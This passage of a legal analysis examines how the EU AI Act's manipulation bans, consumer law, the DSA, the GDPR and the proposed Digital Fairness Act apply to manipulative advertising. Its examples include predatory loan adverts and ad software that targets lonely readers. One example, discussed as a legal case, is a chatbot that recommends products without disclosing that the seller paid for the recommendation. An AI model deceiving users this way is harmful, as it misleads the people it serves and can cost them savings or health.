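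The lender's best remaining argument is that the advert didn't distort borrowers' behaviour, because desperate people might have taken out a similar loan anyway. Harm is easier to show if the lender can predict that many borrowers will fall deeper into debt. The advert is therefore probably illegal if the loan is predatory. The Commission's own example in paragraph 110 is very similar, and some respondents in CEPS's analysis also mentioned high-interest lending to people in distress. An affordable loan offered to the same people would probably be legal.

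FEDMA had argued that it would be unacceptable to prohibit the advertising of a business practice that the Act allows as high-risk. Credit scoring is one such practice, so a lender could legally use AI to assess applicants and still break the law in how it uses AI to find them. This is less odd than FEDMA suggested, because carefully checking who can repay a loan does not justify a lender in aiming adverts at people who probably can't repay it.

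In the third case, a chatbot recommends a product without disclosing that the seller has paid for the recommendation. It would be hard to call this subliminal, for the reason given in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, though the user's ignorance of the payment might fit the Commission's broader description. Deception is a better fit. If the chatbot describes itself as independent, that claim is false. If it only omits the payment, an authority would have to argue that an apparently neutral recommendation is misleading. Paragraph 80 of the Guidelines supports that argument, because it says that even accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a way that distorts their decision. Telling users that they are talking to an AI would not solve the problem, since they would still not know about the payment.

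Many users would trust the recommendation less if they knew about the payment, so material distortion is plausible. Whether the ban applies then depends largely on the product. If the chatbot recommends mediocre headphones, the harm is too small for the ban to apply. If it recommends an unsuitable investment that costs someone their savings, or a supplement that someone takes instead of an effective medicine, the harm could easily be significant.

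### What force the Guidelines have

Authorities and courts do not have to follow any of these interpretations, because the Guidelines are non-binding and authoritative interpretation is left to the Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). In February 2025 the Commission approved only a draft, and the Guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2025). BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates their enactment to July 2025, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists all the official language versions as available since 29 July.

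The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the penalties regime started on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Member states had until the same day to designate the market surveillance authorities that enforce the bans. These authorities can impose the Act's highest fines, and under paragraph 53 of the Guidelines they can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a consumer group or a rival advertiser. If a case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the practice is illegal, so that companies do not face different decisions in different countries.

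The ban that the *Digital Omnibus on AI* added to Article 5 in 2026 does not bear on ordinary advertising.

Under paragraph 57 of the Guidelines, authorities should interpret the scope of the bans narrowly because breaches carry the highest fines. This conflicts with Paul, Weiss's reading that the Guidelines generally call for a broad interpretation, although the Commission does want to stop companies from circumventing the bans. A narrow interpretation should help advertisers in borderline cases, such as a loan advert aimed at people waiting for payday or a chatbot that never claims to be independent.

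## Manipulative advertising that the ban does not reach

Most manipulative adverts fall short of significant harm, so other EU laws have to deal with them. A shop that puts a false countdown clock on its €90 running shoes still breaks the UCPD, however small the harm. The directive's annex lists practices that are always illegal, including falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush people into buying.

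A harder case is a clothes shop whose bidding software detects that one reader buys more after midnight, when they are lonely, and shows them adverts only then. The adverts are accurate, and each purchase costs about €60. That is not significant harm, and loneliness is not on the exploitation ban's list of vulnerabilities. It is much less clear whether any other EU law prohibits the practice.

### What the other laws forbid

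The UCPD applies to every trader that sells to consumers, whether or not it uses AI. The clothes advert is accurate, so it is not misleading. It is probably not aggressive either, because an aggressive practice must involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer. An authority could still use the directive's general clause, which prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort behaviour. However, the authority would usually have to show an effect on the average consumer, and the average consumer is not someone who is lonely at midnight. The clause also protects groups that are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but loneliness does not fit easily into those categories.

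The Digital Services Act (DSA) has more specific rules, but its limits on profiling for adverts apply only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms may not choose adverts by profiling minors, or by profiling anyone with "special categories" of data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. They must also label personalised adverts and disclose the advertiser and the targeting criteria, as Inside Privacy explains. The reader in the example is an adult, and loneliness is not a special category unless the software infers it from something like a diagnosis of depression. If the advert appears on a newspaper's website, these rules usually don't apply.

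The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs whether a company may use personal data. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must meet stricter conditions for special categories of data, such as health data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, notes in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that the DSA's ban on using special categories applies even where the GDPR would allow the processing. So a newspaper can use health data to choose adverts for a reader who has validly consented, but a social network cannot do so even with consent.

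The GDPR also requires companies to tell people about some automated decisions. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, that duty covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a clothes advert would rarely have. If the reader has given valid consent to tracking, the shop has probably complied with the GDPR.

*Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes that the Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD) bans subliminal techniques in commercials. The directive covers television, streaming services and video-sharing platforms, and its ban applies even if a commercial involves no AI and causes no significant harm. It is therefore stricter than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. It does not affect the clothes shop, however, because the shop's adverts are plainly visible.

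The clothes advert is therefore probably legal, although an ambitious authority could challenge it under the UCPD's general clause.

### The industry's case for existing law

By then the Commission was preparing the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a new consumer-protection law. On 14 July 2025 IAB Europe (2025) and ten other associations, six of them national IABs, wrote to two commissioners to argue that the DFA should be "a last resort". They wanted the Commission to enforce the UCPD, the DSA and the GDPR first, and to propose new rules only for specific, proven problems. They argued that overlapping laws would confuse companies, authorities and users.

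The letter lists the likely topics of the new law and the rules that already cover each one. Its argument is limited because it describes adverts that use sensitive data as prohibited "for online platforms", which leaves out newspapers, shops and apps that are not platforms. For these, the letter relies on the GDPR and on the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), an industry standard for recording people's consent choices. The TCF does not support the use of sensitive data, but a company can advertise without it.

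IAB Europe has been inconsistent about how much the AI Act contributes to regulating advertising. The letter cites the Act once, as one of four laws against dark patterns. IAB Europe's summary of the letter lists the Act among the laws that already regulate personalised advertising, consent, dark patterns and influencer marketing. In its October response to the Commission's consultation, IAB Europe (2025) omitted the Act from its list of laws that already regulate digital advertising comprehensively. The Act reappeared in February 2026 in *Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) Europe responded* (2026), a reply to criticism from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

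For most adverts, citing the AI Act adds almost nothing, because Recital 29 and the harm threshold together keep them outside the bans. The Act matters more for adverts for predatory loans, gambling and dangerous health products. In those cases it brings higher fines, names poverty as a vulnerability and also binds the company that supplied the AI tool, which may never deal with consumers. These advantages do not help people whose vulnerability is loneliness.

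FEDMA, not IAB Europe, asked for wording to protect AI-powered marketing, so it would be unfair to accuse IAB Europe of getting advertising out of the Act and then citing the Act as protection. IAB Europe's October response also shows that its argument can be made without the AI Act, because the argument depends on whether the older laws work.

The October response also asked the Commission to offer guidance first and then aim enforcement at "harmful or intentional practices". If authorities took that literally, the clothes shop would face little risk of enforcement, because nobody there intended to exploit loneliness and the harm from each purchase is small.

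### What the Commission's reviews found

The Commission's main evidence is its *Fitness Check* of October 2024, which evaluated the UCPD and two other directives, on consumer rights and unfair contract terms, for the years 2017 to 2023. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the review found that the three directives were still necessary and that their broad principles gave businesses certainty. But it also found gaps and legal uncertainties that "significantly affect consumers and businesses alike". The associations' letter reported only the favourable findings, saying that the review had shown "no lack of rules".

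*Digital Fairness Act a necessary safeguard or unnecessary duplication*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, describes what the Commission's working paper meant by unfair personalisation, including targeted adverts that exploit emotional states or financial stress. The clothes shop example is very similar.

IAB Europe's objection about timing is better. The *Fitness Check*'s evaluation period ended in 2023, and the DSA did not apply to all platforms until February 2024, so the review could offer little evidence of how well the DSA works. But IAB Europe is wrong to claim in its letter that the DSA entered into force only after the review was complete, since the Commission published the review eight months after the DSA began applying to all platforms.

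The European Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks*, published on 29 October 2026, compares how the advertising market works with the aims of EU law on privacy, safety and competition. It concludes that the market harms advertisers and publishers as well as citizens, and that growing use of AI could make this worse. It also finds that the DSA has so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' measures to prevent harm from their advertising systems work, and that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, has brought only piecemeal improvements in transparency.

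These findings weaken the claim that existing law is enough, because without that transparency it is hard for anyone, including IAB Europe, to show that the law is working. They don't show how many adverts manipulate people. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a press release by the European consumer organisation, cites a study the Commission published in 2022, which found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. But that figure is about interfaces rather than adverts, and existing law already prohibited many of the patterns, so it supports the case for better enforcement at least as much as the case for new rules.

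The Commission accepts that insufficient enforcement is partly to blame for weak consumer protection. *Digital Fairness Act*, the European Parliament's page tracking the legislative file, lists it first among the Commission's explanations, followed by legal uncertainty.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission proposed the DFA on 11 November 2026. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keeping the existing rules and adding new ones. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the main reason for using a regulation is that the Commission can itself enforce only directly applicable rules. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, close to the AI Act's 7%. The industry had asked for better enforcement, and these powers would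 provide some.

Three of the new articles bear on manipulation and personalisation. None of them requires significant harm.

| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | DFA, Article 10: interfaces | DFA, Article 12: adverts | DFA, Article 13: prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where AI is used? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harm | Significant, and at least reasonably likely | Not required | Not required | Reasonably likely, with no stated minimum |
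| Whom it protects | Everyone (a); people vulnerable through age, disability or a specific social or economic situation (b) | All consumers | Minors, and anyone profiled with special categories of data | Minors and vulnerable consumers |
| What the company must know | Intent not required | Nothing specified | With "reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor | With "reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor or vulnerable |

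Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA has a similar rule, but it applies only to platforms and exempts practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the proposal would also ban ten specific dark patterns outright, including fake notifications. These bans would spare authorities the complex assessments that have slowed enforcement of existing law.

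Article 12 extends the DSA's two limits on advertising profiling to companies that are not platforms. A newspaper could no longer show adverts chosen using health data, even to readers who had agreed to it. This closes the loophole that the associations had inadvertently described in their letter.

Article 12 would not protect the lonely reader, however. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission had preferred, in its impact assessment, a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, which the proposal leaves out. As a result, the proposal protects vulnerable adults more explicitly against personalised prices than against personalised adverts. Article 13 might apply if the shop raised its prices after midnight because it knew the reader was vulnerable, but Article 12 would not apply if the shop only timed its adverts.

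The shop's lawyers would have to look instead at Article 5(3), which rewrites the UCPD's test of vulnerability. Besides disability, age and credulity, it covers any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, regard this as clarifying the existing interpretation of the UCPD, under which vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Severe loneliness after a bereavement might qualify, but ordinary boredom would not. Even then, an authority would have to show that the advert was unfair under the general clause.

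### Vague terms and sensitive data

The Austrian association iab austria criticised the proposal the next day and backed IAB Europe's position. According to medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it objected to possible limits on personalised advertising that rely on criteria such as "dynamic vulnerability" and "emotional distress", which it considered hard to establish objectively. Neither term appears in the vulnerability test in Article 5(3), and Article 12 restricts adverts only where they involve minors or special categories of data. The criticism applies more to the *Fitness Check*'s concern about emotional states, or to the wider ban that the Commission left out, than to these two articles.

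The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), which represents technology companies, came closer to the published wording. Its press release, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), correctly quotes the words "misfortune" and "impair the consumer's judgment" and calls the definition "vague, dynamic, and subjective". The quoted words come from the UCPD's rules on aggressive selling, which require the trader to be aware of the misfortune. Under the new test, it could be enough that the trader should have foreseen it. That change gives companies some reason to worry.

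Both associations argue that companies would have to collect sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable. IAB Europe had made the same point in February about proposals for mandatory vulnerability assessments. The Commission seems to have anticipated the objection, because Articles 12 and 13 state that traders need not process additional data to work out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. Article 5(3) is less reassuring, though, if it holds companies responsible for what they could have foreseen.

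Yet some of the data already exists. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, recalls that the site had found advertising categories ranging from "Moms who shop like crazy" to gambling addiction. A company that buys such a category knows whom it is targeting without monitoring anyone further. The objection is stronger for a company like the clothes shop, whose software has found a weakness without labelling it. The shop might need to know more about its customers to check what the software had learned. But it could also set the software to ignore the time of day, which would require less data.

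CCIA Europe also complains about overlap with the DSA, the GDPR and consumer law, each of which has its own authorities. Article 12 reduces the overlap on personalised adverts by exempting platforms that the DSA's equivalent rules already cover. The complaint is stronger on dark patterns, and Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, also wants the relationship with the DSA clarified.

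Other critics find the proposal too weak. Dachwitz calls it a missed opportunity because it leaves tracking and the trade in personal data largely untouched, days after the Commission's own study described the damage they do. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that it still expects people to protect themselves. Companies would mostly have to let users turn off addictive features such as autoplay, which keep people in front of adverts for longer. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. BEUC supports the proposal and argues that the DSA and the AI Act are too limited in scope to replace a general consumer law.

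Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. Either could propose restoring the wider ban on adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, or narrowing Article 5(3) to misfortunes that the trader actually knows about.
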